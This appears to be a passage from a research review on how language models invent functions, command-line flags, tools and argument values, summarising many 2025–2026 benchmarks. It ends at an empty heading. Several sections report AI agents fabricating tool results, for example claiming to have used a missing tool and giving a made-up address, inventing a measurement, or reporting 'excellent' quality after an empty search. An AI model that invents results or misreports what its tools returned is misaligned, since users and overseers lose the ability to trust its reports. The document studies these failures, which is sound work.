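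Functions inside a private project are the extreme case, because no public model has trained on them. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. Half the snippets called public libraries and half called the project's own functions. On average, the models got 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the internal calls wrong. The larger models did only slightly better. Gao and colleagues also list private code among the settings where invention is more likely.

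Chen and colleagues give an example of how such an error arises, taken from an open-source Java project. The code had to read from an object whether a character in a simulation would react to an event. The object had a function `setReact` to store the answer, and in Java the matching function to read a value usually begins with `get`. CodeLlama-7B followed this convention and wrote `getReact`, but the programmer had called the function `willReact`. The correct name was not available to the model because the snippets in its prompt did not include the right file.

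Even when the prompt included references to valid functions, the four models got 44% of the internal calls wrong, so missing information was only part of the problem. The study was preliminary, with 100 snippets of each kind, and its definition of hallucination includes misusing a real function. The models were also weak by current standards and could not open the project's files. A modern agent can read the file that defines `willReact` before calling it, so the 85% figure is not a good estimate of how often such an agent would get these calls wrong.

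### Functions that change after training

A model can have learned a library well, but in the wrong version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (April 2026) tests how models respond when the prompt contains correct information that conflicts with what they learned. Its dataset contains 270 changes to popular Python libraries for data science and machine learning, including NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch. In 45 cases the developers had deprecated or removed a function and recommended a replacement. In 128 they had modified a function, often by changing a single parameter, and in 97 they had added a new function.

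All the changes date from after December 2023, and all 11 models were trained on earlier data. Ten were open models from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026, although today's models have the same difficulty with any library that has changed since their training.

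Each model had to write a short program that used the changed function. In one condition, the prompt contained only a brief description of the change. In another, it also contained the function's official documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program had adopted the change at least in part. The researchers then ran the programs that passed this check, using the library version that introduced the change.

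With only the description, 75% of the programs adopted the change, and 43% of those ran. The documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. Modified functions were the hardest. Even with the documentation, only 58% of the programs that adopted the change ran, compared with 64% for new functions and 77% for replacements. The researchers suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most with what the model has learned. In many of the failures, the model used the right function but ignored the change to its parameters.

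In the most favourable condition, the models also had to reason step by step and check their code against the documentation. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not adopt the change and 781 adopted it but did not run.

Given its documentation, the models almost always at least tried to use a new function. The paper reports that in 63% of the failures to adopt the new function, the model used a nonexistent one instead. Its adoption rates imply only 19 failures to adopt among 1,067 programs, so the 63% represents 12 programs. Ten of the 19 failures came from one model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

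In 82 (42%) of the 195 programs that did not adopt the change, the model ignored the update completely. For example, GPT-4o mini received the documentation for NumPy's new function `unique_values` but called the older `unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. Another 16% used only the outdated function, and 12% mixed old and new. Ignoring documentation is a different fault from inventing a name, and it can be harmless. NumPy still has `unique`, so GPT-4o mini's program would run correctly, though it did not do what the user asked.

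Wrong use of the updated function caused 52.1% of the 781 execution failures. The largest group, 26.6% of all failures, had the wrong parameters. That label covers unsupported parameters, missing parameters, and arguments in the wrong order or of the wrong type, so the share of invented parameters must be lower. A further 16% came from false assumptions about what the function does, and some of these programs also contained inventions, such as calls to a nonexistent function on the result. The other 47.9% of failures were unrelated to the update, and most were syntax errors or similar mistakes. GPT-5 mini assigned all the labels, which matched the researchers' judgment on 45 of the 50 failures they checked, so small differences between categories are not reliable.

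### Results for models of 2026

*LibEvoBench* (June 2026) gives the clearest figures for recent models. It records which functions and parameters existed in each of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, so it can distinguish invented names, which existed in none of these versions, from names that belong to another version. The table shows how often models produced invented names. Each cell gives the lowest and highest rates among the three libraries.

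| Model | Functions, when completing code | Functions, from a description alone | Parameters, when writing a call | Parameters, when reciting a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5–3.7% | 1.5–6.7% | 2.4–5.0% | 6.1–16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0–11.8% | 1.3–9.7% | 2.7–4.8% | 6.0–16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.6–11.3% | 8.1–28.1% | 2.1–4.8% | 6.0–20.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2–15.6% | 8.1–29.3% | 2.5–5.4% | 11.2–29.2% |

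The first and third columns are closest to ordinary programming. In the first, the model saw the library version, a description of the function it needed, and real code from GitHub with one call missing. In the third, it also had the function's name and only had to write the arguments. The model invented many more parameters when it had to recite a whole signature from memory, because that meant listing every parameter, including ones it would normally leave out.

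The rate of invented functions in PyTorch code fell from 15.6% with GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to 3.7% with GPT-5.5, released a year later. The rate of invented parameters in ordinary calls hardly declined, but it was already low and may include valid parameters that the signatures do not list. All the figures are for functions that changed between library versions. Models were more accurate on functions that had stayed the same, so the rates for ordinary code are probably lower.

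*LibEvoBench* reports that models mostly confuse real functions rather than invent them, which is true of GPT-5.5 but not of every model and library. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed PyTorch code, 11.8% of its answers were functions that never existed and 7.9% were real functions that did not fit. Names from the wrong library version made up about 1% or less of the functions for the models in the table, but between 4.0% and 9.5% of the parameters that the three newest models recited, depending on the model and library.

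Telling a model which version to use did not improve its choice of function. The models could not look anything up, and in the main tests they had to answer without reasoning first. Three of them scored higher on PyTorch when allowed to reason, but they still did worse on functions that had changed, and the gap still widened with newer releases.

Results differ for libraries that have been reorganized more drastically. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) asked 17 models to write code for three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 72% of its attempts for version 0.43, 43% for version 1.3 and 85% for version 2.0. Code that ran but produced a warning about a deprecated feature also counted as failing, so the failure rates are not rates of invention. Weaker models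 mostly failed because they imported something that was not there. Stronger ones failed more often with a warning, which means that the names they used still existed.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) also found more outdated names than invented ones. They gave GPT-5 and four other models 300 tasks that use fast-changing frameworks for building AI applications, such as LangChain. GPT-5's programs contained 168 faults in their import lines. Of these, 49 were outdated imports, 35 were attempts to import a real item from the wrong place, and 28 named something that did not exist. In a separate example, GPT-5.2 tried to import a PDF loader from a part of LangChain that no longer contained it. The study's counts cover only imports, not functions and parameters invented later in a program.

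These tests all use self-contained tasks, whereas an agent usually works in a repository with its own functions and fixed library versions. The nearest result comes from Rasyidi and Faiz, who tested GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, on the same small Qiskit tasks. When they asked for version 1.3, 25% of the agent's programs passed on that version, but 69% passed on version 2.0. The agent had apparently written for the newer version.

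*LibEvoBench* argues that testing models without tools still matters for agents, because an agent writes hundreds of calls in one pass and looks something up only when it recognizes that it might be wrong. This applies most clearly to real functions that do the wrong job, because they can fail without raising an error. Calling an invented function usually does raise an error, but if the agent's tests never reach the call, the mistake can remain until a user triggers it.

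## Measuring invented command-line flags

An agent in a terminal controls most programs through flags such as `--sort=time`. A flag works much like a function parameter, but a model usually has less information about which flags exist. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open models turn plain requests into commands. On average, the models got 22% of the commands exactly right from memory and 73% with the tools' documentation in the prompt. These results do not show how many of the wrong commands contained an invented flag, and few other studies have counted invented flags separately.

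### Why flags invite guessing

Most command-line tools follow the same loose conventions. A short flag is one dash and a letter, a long flag is two dashes and a word, and many flags have both forms, such as `-r` and `--reverse` in `sort`. Some pairs, such as `-h` and `--help`, work almost everywhere. A model that has learned these conventions can often correctly guess a flag it has never seen.

But nobody enforces the conventions. The flag `-r` reverses the order in `sort` and `ls`, while in `cp` it copies a folder and its contents. The remote login program `ssh` takes a port number after `-p`. The related program `scp`, which copies files, uses `-P` for the port because its `-p` preserves the files' original dates.

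A single dash followed by several letters can be either several flags or one. In `ls -lt`, the letters are two separate flags, `-l` and `-t`. In `find . -name "*.jpg"`, `-name` is a single flag, and `--name` produces an error. This causes trouble for checkers as well as models. In 30% of the valid commands that Althoubi's checker wrongly rejected, the flag it missed was a single dash followed by several letters.

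Large tools also have subcommands with flags of their own. `git -C photos status` runs Git's `status` command in the folder `photos`, but in `git commit -C`, the same flag makes Git reuse the message of an earlier commit. A model therefore has to get a flag's position right as well as its name.

Flags can also differ between operating systems. On Linux, `stat -c %s photo.jpg` prints the size of a file, but on a Mac the command is `stat -f %z photo.jpg`. The Linux version of `stat` also has an `-f` flag, but it reports on the whole file system. Commands vary even more across network equipment. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, give the example of displaying a router's IPv6 routes, which takes `show route table inet6.0` on Juniper devices and `show route ipv6 unicast` on Cisco devices that run the IOS XR system. In one case they describe,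 GPT-4.1 assumed that a Cisco router ran a different Cisco system, IOS XE, and wrote a configuration that did not fit.

Finally, the model usually has no schema for the flags. A typical agent runs every command through one tool, whose schema has a single text parameter, so a command with an invented flag still satisfies the schema. Developers could write a separate schema for each program, but Li and colleagues consider it impractical to put even hundreds of schemas into a prompt, and Kali Linux, the system they studied, offers more than 2,000 packages of tools. Unless the agent reads the help text first, it writes flags from memory.

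### How KaliBench works

Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security specialists, includes many obscure tools along with familiar ones such as Git. Li and colleagues gave the official documentation of 2,372 tools to Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, and had it write requests in plain English with a matching command for each. After several rounds of checking and removing near-duplicates, they kept 8,504 pairs covering 1,642 tools. They used 5,000 pairs as test questions and set the rest aside for training.

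Every open model answered the 5,000 questions under three conditions:

- **No help:** the model received only the request.
- **Tool list:** it also received the names of 20 tools, one of which was the right one.
- **Documentation:** it also received the official documentation of the candidate tools.

The instructions told the models not to invent flags. The models could not run anything, and the researchers compared each answer with a reference command. They scored the choice of tool, the flags, and the positional arguments, which are values that stand on their own, such as file names. The score for flags is

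flag score = 2*H* / (*N* + *G*)

where *G* is the number of flags in the reference command, *N* is the number the model wrote, and *H* is the number of reference flags it got right. The short and long forms of a flag count as the same flag, and the score ignores any value that follows it. A command is exactly right only if the tool and all the arguments match.

Suppose the request is to sort a list of file sizes from largest to smallest, and the reference command is `sort --numeric-sort --reverse sizes.txt`.

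| The model's command | What is wrong | Flag score | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sort -n -r sizes.txt` | Nothing | 100% | Yes |
| `sort -n --descending sizes.txt` | An invented flag | 50% | No |
| `sort -n --unique sizes.txt` | A real flag, but the wrong one | 50% | No |
| `sort -n sizes.txt` | A missing flag | 67% | No |

An invented flag and a wrongly chosen real one receive the same score, so neither the flag score nor the share of exact commands measures how often models invent flags. A command can also be inexact because the model chose another tool, gave a flag the wrong value or swapped two file names.

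### The effect of the manual

The table gives the averages over 24 configurations of open models, with between 8 and 753 billion parameters.

| | No help | Tool list | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool | 72.0% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Flag score | 45.1% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Score for positional arguments | 61.1% | 68.2% | 90.1% |
| Command exactly right | 22.3% | 28.3% | 73.1% |

With the list of names, the models almost always chose the right tool, but the flag score rose by less than four points. Adding the documentation barely changed the choice of tool but raised the flag score by 39 points. The models evidently understood most of the requests, since they could usually find the right flags once they had the documentation. They lacked knowledge of the particular tool, and its name provided little of it.

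The averages include three versions of a model that the researchers trained on KaliBench itself, but leaving these out changes the share of exact commands by only about a point. A more serious concern is that Qwen3-Max wrote the requests from the documentation, so they may echo the manual's wording and be easier for a model to match to it than a real user's request would be. Li and colleagues tested this by rewording the requests for eight of the configurations. Paraphrasing changed the average total score by at most 0.6 points in any condition. Introducing grammatical errors and dropping words lowered it by 3.2 points without help and by 1.1 points with the documentation.

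The benefit of the manual could be larger than the table suggests. The researchers limited the input to 8,192 tokens and cut documentation that did not fit, so some prompts may have lacked the relevant flag. But an agent has to find the right manual itself. In *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens tested 22 small open models on everyday Linux tasks and used an automatic search to add manual pages, worked examples or both to the prompt. They found that these additions could make the models perform worse when the search was poorly designed.

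Stronger models depend less on the documentation. GLM-5.2, the largest open model in the test, had a flag score of 75.3% from memory and 88.4% with the documentation. The tool list lowered its score slightly, to 71.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.4% from memory, about the average for open models given the documentation. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol and two other commercial systems only from memory.

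| System | Requests answered | Exactly right, of those answered | Exactly right, of all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4,988 | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 4,633 | 55.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,675 | 59.9% | 44.0% |

Claude Opus 5 left more than a quarter of the requests unanswered, and the last column counts these as wrong. Many Kali tools are made for breaking into systems, and Li and colleagues suspect that the providers' safety restrictions blocked some requests. The 44.0% therefore mostly reflects which requests Claude answered rather than how accurate its flags were. The middle column removes this effect, but the comparison is still not entirely fair because each system answered a different set of requests.

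A command with an invented flag cannot match a valid reference, so the share of commands with invented flags can be no higher than the share of inexact commands. For GPT-5.6-Sol, that is at most 38%. The true share is probably far lower. The model scored only 71.5% on positional arguments, well below its flag score, so many of its mistakes must have been in other parts of the command.

### Invented flags in the first draft of the test

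KaliBench's closest figure to an invention rate comes from its construction. When the researchers inspected the first commands from Qwen3-Max, they found invented or misspelled options in more than half, such as `--silent` for a tool whose flag is `--silence`. Qwen3-Max had each tool's documentation, and its instructions allowed only documented flags.

The researchers removed the bad commands in several steps. A language model compared each command with the documentation and rejected 53.8% of the first batch because they used bad flags or did not carry out the request. This left 413 tools without a valid command, so the researchers generated new ones and checked again. They then ran the surviving commands in an isolated copy of Kali Linux and rejected another 12%. In a final review, people examined the suspicious cases and found a further 4.9% to be invalid for various reasons. One of these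 commands used `--g` with the emulator QEMU, whose documented flag is `-g`.

This seems to conflict with the large benefit of documentation in the main test, but the two tasks differed. Qwen3-Max had to think up 10 to 13 requests for every tool and the commands to fulfil them, which may have led it to invent features for simple tools with few options. The models in the main test only had to answer requests that had already passed the checks, so nearly all of the requests had a valid command. The main test therefore provides little evidence of how models respond when users ask for something a tool cannot do, as they sometimes do. Models often went along with requests for fictional packages, so they may also invent flags to satisfy an impossible request.

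### Four recurring mistakes

Li and colleagues describe four patterns that recurred across models but do not report how common each one was. The examples below show the same mistakes in everyday tools.

| Pattern | A command that fails | A command that works |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing the short and long forms | `sort -reverse names.txt` | `sort --reverse names.txt` |
| Turning a positional argument into a flag | `mkdir --name photos` | `mkdir photos` |
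| Making up a long form for a tool that has only short ones | `ssh --port 2222 server` | `ssh -p 2222 server` |
| Confusing singular and plural | `tar -cf site.tar --excludes='*.tmp' site` | `tar -cf site.tar --exclude='*.tmp' site` |

All four commands fail with an error message, but small variations on them can succeed. On Linux, `ls` treats `-all` as the three flags `-a`, `-l` and `-l`, so someone who meant `--all` gets the hidden files they wanted, along with details they did not ask for. Leaving off a plural "s" is often harmless too. For example, `mkdir --parent` works on most Linux systems because the program accepts it as an abbreviation of `--parents`. A count of error messages would miss both mistakes.

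### Evidence from other tests and from agents at work

Researchers have checked millions of package references against registries, but no comparable work exists for flags. Most studies of agents in a terminal either count all command errors together or record only whether the task succeeded.

Nakamura and Eguchi provide the most useful figure from real work. They studied a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that 105 engineers used in 2025 while building and running a large demonstration network for a trade show in Tokyo. The chatbot could send commands to routers and switches from four manufacturers and look up each device's operating system, but it had no list of valid commands. Of the 1,427 commands it sent, 213 (14.9%) failed with a syntax error.

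That percentage covers every kind of syntax error, and commands for network devices consist mostly of keywords rather than flags. It also leaves out commands that a device accepted but didn't do the job. When one engineer asked for all links with a certain protocol and the wrong packet size, GPT-4.1 tried to do two steps in one command. The Cisco routers rejected the command as invalid, while the Juniper routers ran their version and returned nothing useful.

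Althoubi also tried his checker on 42 commands that a Claude model had written, and all of them were valid. A model with a true error rate of about 2% could easily produce 42 valid commands in a row. The thousands of invalid commands in his main test cannot be used to estimate a model's error rate, because he made them by altering valid ones.

An invalid flag may have little effect on whether an agent completes its task. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by terminal agents, of which 1,184 failed, and identified the decisive error in each failure. It had no category for flags, but an invented flag would probably fall under gaps in the agent's knowledge of a subject, tool or programming interface. Such gaps caused 24.0% of the failures, while false assumptions about the task or the environment caused 30.7%. However, 71% of the successful runs contained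 at least one error from which the agent recovered, and a rejected flag is among the easier errors to notice.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its agents worked almost entirely through `curl`, a command for sending web requests, and made shell errors at similar rates in successful and failed tasks. The paper concludes that agents generally recover from individual errors, but it does not separate bad flags from other shell errors.

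An agent that writes a nonexistent flag into documentation without running the command gets no error message. *DoGBench* (2026) reviewed user documentation written by agents and found fabricated content in 6.1% of submissions, a category that covers invented classes and web addresses for programs as well as flags. False descriptions of real features were much more common, at 36.6%.

Older tests of shell commands mainly reveal mistakes other than invented flags. In the *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), for example, the leading models correctly chose `cp` to copy a folder but left out the required `-R` flag.

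In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each token in correct commands for common Linux tools. The first token, which names the tool, was on average about 10,000 times less probable than the tokens after it. They concluded that the model was unlikely to choose the right tool, but would probably get the flags right if it did. This seems to contradict the results from Kali Linux.

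Part of this gap may be unrelated to tools. The models in the study often began their answers with formatting marks, even when told not to, which makes a tool's name less probable as the first token. The later tokens include file names that the model could copy from the request. Still, both findings could be correct, because training data contains many examples of `find` and `grep` but probably few of an obscure security tool. Models also recall common library functions far better than rare ones. If familiarity explains the difference, agents would benefit most from reading the help text of rarely used tools.

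## Measuring invented tools and arguments in structured tool calls

Models can invent tools even in structured tool calls, where the harness gives them every tool's name and parameters. They only have to copy these, whereas an agent that writes a shell command usually has to remember the flags. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that some models made up a tool or misused an irrelevant one more than 90% of the time. They concluded that training models to reason makes the problem worse.

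Invented tool names are less of a concern in later tests, where newer models seldom call a tool that is not on their list. Reasoning often helps them decline to make such calls. They invent argument values far more often, and these errors are harder to notice.

### SimpleToolHalluBench

Yin and colleagues built a test called SimpleToolHalluBench, in which the model never has the tool it needs and should say so. They started with 349 tools from a safety benchmark and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. Reviewers then removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, which left 296 tools.

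In the *no-tool* condition, the model has no tools, and the user asks it to use one by name. In one example, the user asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to find a restaurant's address with the tool `get_restaurant_address`. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. In the *distractor* condition, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the question is about the weather.

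Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses. A response fails if the model claims to have the missing tool, calls it, tries to create a replacement or simply answers the question. It passes if the model admits that it lacks the tool, or only explains how the user could call such a tool if they had it. Each condition has its own rate:

hallucination rate = failed responses ÷ 296

Yin and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and agreed with the vast majority, but they do not report how many they checked.

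The rates also include misuse of real tools. For example, a model fails if it uses the calculator to answer the weather question. In the no-tool condition, the instructions describe the model only as a helpful assistant, so it has no list of tools to compare with the user's request. This resembles the requests for fictional packages, which models often went along with. In the distractor condition, the instructions explain how to call a tool and present the answer, but don't mention declining.

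### Does reasoning lead to more invention?

In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on artificial tasks that require tools. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. One copy called the tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first. The tasks, rewards and other settings were the same.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No-tool rate | Distractor rate | Average reward on similar tasks |
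|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The copy that reasoned first failed almost every test, but not because of a general decline. Its scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than three points, and it became better at using tools that it did have, with its score on a separate tool-use benchmark rising from 13.6% to 23.5%.

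However, this copy also learned much more from its training, as the last column shows. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so neither copy earned a reward for declining. The copy that mastered the tasks may have learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns a reward. Comparing the two copies at a point where they earned the same reward would help separate this effect from the effect of reasoning.

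A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Yin and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools, and both hallucination rates still rose as training went on. Practice with tools cannot be the whole explanation. But every maths problem has an answer, so this training did not reward declining either. The model may have learned to always answer, whether or not it reasoned first. To test that, the researchers would have needed to train another copy to answer the same problems without reasoning.

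They also compared existing models with and without reasoning:

| Models compared | No-tool rate, without → with reasoning | Distractor rate, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, two versions | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, two versions | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
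| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, two versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |

Both rates rose in all eight pairs, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But only the first two rows compare a single model with reasoning off and on. The other pairs are separately trained versions, which may differ in ways besides reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also judged its own responses.

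In the two direct comparisons, the effect was mostly small. Switching reasoning on added only four failures for Qwen3-8B in the no-tool condition, although it added 61 in the distractor condition. For Qwen3-32B, it added 11 and 12, respectively. These increases are all much smaller than the rise from 34.8% to 90.2% after training. The experiments are good evidence that reasoning training can ruin a small model's ability to decline if it never rewards declining, but much weaker evidence that reasoning itself causes the failures.

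### Newer models and longer lists of tools

Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested that question better in *System 1 agents*. They switched reasoning on and off in nine open models with between 4 and 74 billion parameters, using the lowest setting for one model whose reasoning could not be switched off. Each model chose from a list of either 42 or 115 tools for analysing medical scans and biological data. The requests included 307 that no tool could serve and 174 that left out a required value.

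None of the more than 30,000 calls named a nonexistent tool. This may be partly because llama.cpp, the software that ran the models, can restrict calls to the listed names. Three of the nine models invented parameter names, in 1.3–3.6% of their calls, and all three did so less often with reasoning on.

Averaged over the nine models, reasoning also made it more likely that a model would hold back when it should:

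| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Declined a request that no tool could serve | 75% | 81% |
| Made up a missing required value | 38% | 13% |

Not every model improved with reasoning on. Three of the nine declined fewer of the impossible requests, and one made up more required values. Two small models also became too reluctant to call tools. One made no call for about a quarter of the requests it could have served, and the other for over a third. But Qwen3.5-35B declined 265 impossible requests instead of 237, while choosing the right tool for only 13 fewer of the 1,645 possible ones. If reasoning itself made models invent tools, Qwen3.5-35B should have declined fewer impossible requests with reasoning on.

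The models still misused existing tools. They declined at least 98% of the time on average when a request had nothing to do with any listed tool, which is the closest match to the distractor condition, but only about half the time when a tool did the right job for a different kind of data.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of almost identical tasks. The agent could complete the first task in each pair but should decline the second, and it had to get both right to pass. When the second task lacked a necessary tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.7% of the pairs, GPT-5.5 passed 75.4% and the much older GPT-4o passed 38.0%. The average was 67%, the highest for any of the study's eight kinds of problem. When the second task lacked a parameter value instead, the average fell to 51%, and the best model passed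 69.4%.

An agent can fail such a test without inventing anything if it tries a poor workaround. Liu and colleagues also did not compare models with reasoning switched on and off, so their results cannot show whether reasoning helps or harms the leading commercial models.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool for 3.9–8.6% of ordinary requests when the right tool was available. The rates rose sharply when the researchers replaced that tool with an equivalent under another name. These figures combine wrong choices with invented tools, so the share of inventions could be much smaller.

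Some agents repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. In the older coding runs that Shan and colleagues examined, 1,220 calls broke a tool's schema, for example by putting a line number where the tool expected a file name. These calls came from 101 of the 4,398 runs, or about 12 per affected run. Only 14 of these calls occurred in runs that solved the task.

### Invented calls and results

An agent can also make up a whole exchange with a tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) checked 13 models for this, counting only runs that it classed as semantically wrong. The share of these runs with a made-up exchange ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

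The harness was partly responsible. Commercial models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response. The harness then accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could run, so the answer contained only what the model expected the tool to return. This happened in 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which the harness recorded no tool call from a commercial model. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its runs with this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format.

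*AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent for tuning metal 3D printers. In 80.4% of the baseline runs, the model wrote a fake tool call as ordinary text. It usually stopped there, so the user would have seen a fragment of code instead of an answer. But in 17.5% of all runs, it also invented the tool's reply. One invented reply gave a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval, which a user could easily have mistaken for a real measurement.

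### Invented values

A schema that says only that a parameter takes text cannot rule out an invented value.

Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes how such a value can mislead a user. Chethan was developing an agent at Siemens that ran on Qwen3-32B and answered questions about a simulated factory, with 12 tools for looking up production data. When asked about defects at the bonding station, where workers glue parts together, the agent searched for a station called `BOND-1`. The search returned no rows because the station's identifier was `S4`. The agent took this to mean that there were no defects and reported that quality at the station was excellent, although the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

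The search was valid, and the database correctly returned an empty result, as it would have for a real station without defects. Neither the agent nor the person reading its report had any indication that the station did not exist.

Chethan then asked the same model 72 ordinary questions, 12 for each of six simulated industries. When the parameters accepted any text, the model made up 31 identifiers (43%), such as `TABLET-PRESS-1` for a machine in a drug factory. The rate was between 33% and 50% in every industry. Only 14 calls returned the correct result, compared with all 72 when the schema listed the valid identifiers.

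In the first version, the schema did not show that the bonding station was called `S4`, so the model could only guess or ask. The 43% therefore measures how often one model guessed when it lacked information, and it would probably be lower for an agent that could look up the stations first. Chethan also gives conflicting accounts of the calls that returned nothing. The results table lists 27 valid searches that returned nothing, separately from the 31 inventions, while the text says that 27 of the inventions returned nothing and the other four caused errors. If the text is right, almost all the inventions failed silently.

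The tests by Tzanis and Klontzas suggest that the problem is common in other open models. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the tested models' calls contained at least one value that came from neither the request nor the schema. Reasoning had no consistent effect on this rate. Most of these values were settings the user had left open, such as file paths and options for training a model. Some may have been sensible choices, because an agent has to pick a training length or rely on a default when the user doesn't give one.

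Making up a required value is harder to defend. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B did this for 62% of the requests that left one out. The researchers counted a response as correct only if the model made the call and left the missing value blank. No model did this for more than 5.7% of these requests, but that figure is misleading because a model that asked the user for the value without making a call got no credit, although most users would want it to ask.

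### Recovering from a wrong call

In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice such mistakes. They took records of agents using tools successfully, cut each one off partway through, and added a wrong call and its result. Nine models then continued from that point as if they had made the call themselves. The table gives the average fall in the share of tasks completed, in percentage points.

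| Planted mistake | Three OpenAI models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| A tool unrelated to the task | 2 | 7 |
| The right tool with no parameters | 3 | 8 |
| A wrong parameter name | 5 | 10 |
| A wrong parameter value | 4 | 16 |

Xiong and colleagues write in their summary that success fell by less than 8% after a wrong tool and, in most cases, by more than 12% after a wrong parameter. Their detailed figures are less clear-cut. Success fell by more than 12 points in only eight of the 27 comparisons involving parameters, all eight with open models. Two Llama models also lost more than 8 points after a wrong tool. GPT-4o recovered well from every type of error, losing at most 3.4 points.

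Wrong values still stand out among the open models. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 13 points after a wrong value but none after a wrong tool. This is probably because an unrelated tool returns an obviously unrelated result, while a call with a wrong value can return a plausible answer to a different question, such as the weather in the wrong city. Xiong and colleagues say that agents tended to accept such results and carry on.

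The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and its wrong tools were real ones that did not suit the task. A call to an invented tool would normally produce an error message, which should make the mistake easier to recover from.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested how models respond when a correctly written call returns missing or corrupted data. Some models made up a value or read the missing data as zero or "none", much like the agent that found no defects at `BOND-1`.

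In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times made up an answer in 7.0% of runs and admitted failure in 82.2%. Most of the agents that made something up had retried once or not at all. This does not prove that retrying prevents fabrication, because an agent that retries has already noticed that something is wrong. Agents made up far more answers when they received partial or misleading data than when they received a permission refusal, which is hard to mistake for data.

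Clearer output from the tool could therefore make a large difference. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites a study by Sethi and colleagues in which an explicit error signal stopped agents from making up answers after a tool failed. In the factory, the database could have returned an error saying that no station was called `BOND-1` instead of an empty list.

When the computer does report an error, recovering usually takes a modest amount of extra work. In the older coding runs, the few extra steps that agents needed to recover used a median of 22,400 tokens. Shan and colleagues left most rejected tool calls out of this calculation because agents rarely tried the same call again. They also studied 79 newer runs by Qwen3.8 in which their checker had found an invalid action. They restarted each run from that action, blocked it and told the agent what was wrong. The average run then took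 52.7 steps instead of 56.0 and used 12% fewer tokens. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without this intervention.

Most of those errors involved missing files and modules rather than invented parameters, and a program could detect all of them. Counting extra steps would not reveal the harm done by an error like `BOND-1`, because the agent had no reason to try again and so took no extra steps.

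## Finding out why a model invents a name

Chethan's factory agent searched for a station called `BOND-1` when its prompt didn't contain the real identifier. Other models write a wrong name even though the right one is in the prompt. The two errors can look identical in a log, but showing the model the correct names would fix only the first. A developer can tell them apart by asking the model for the same call with and without the tool's definition.

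### A test in two steps

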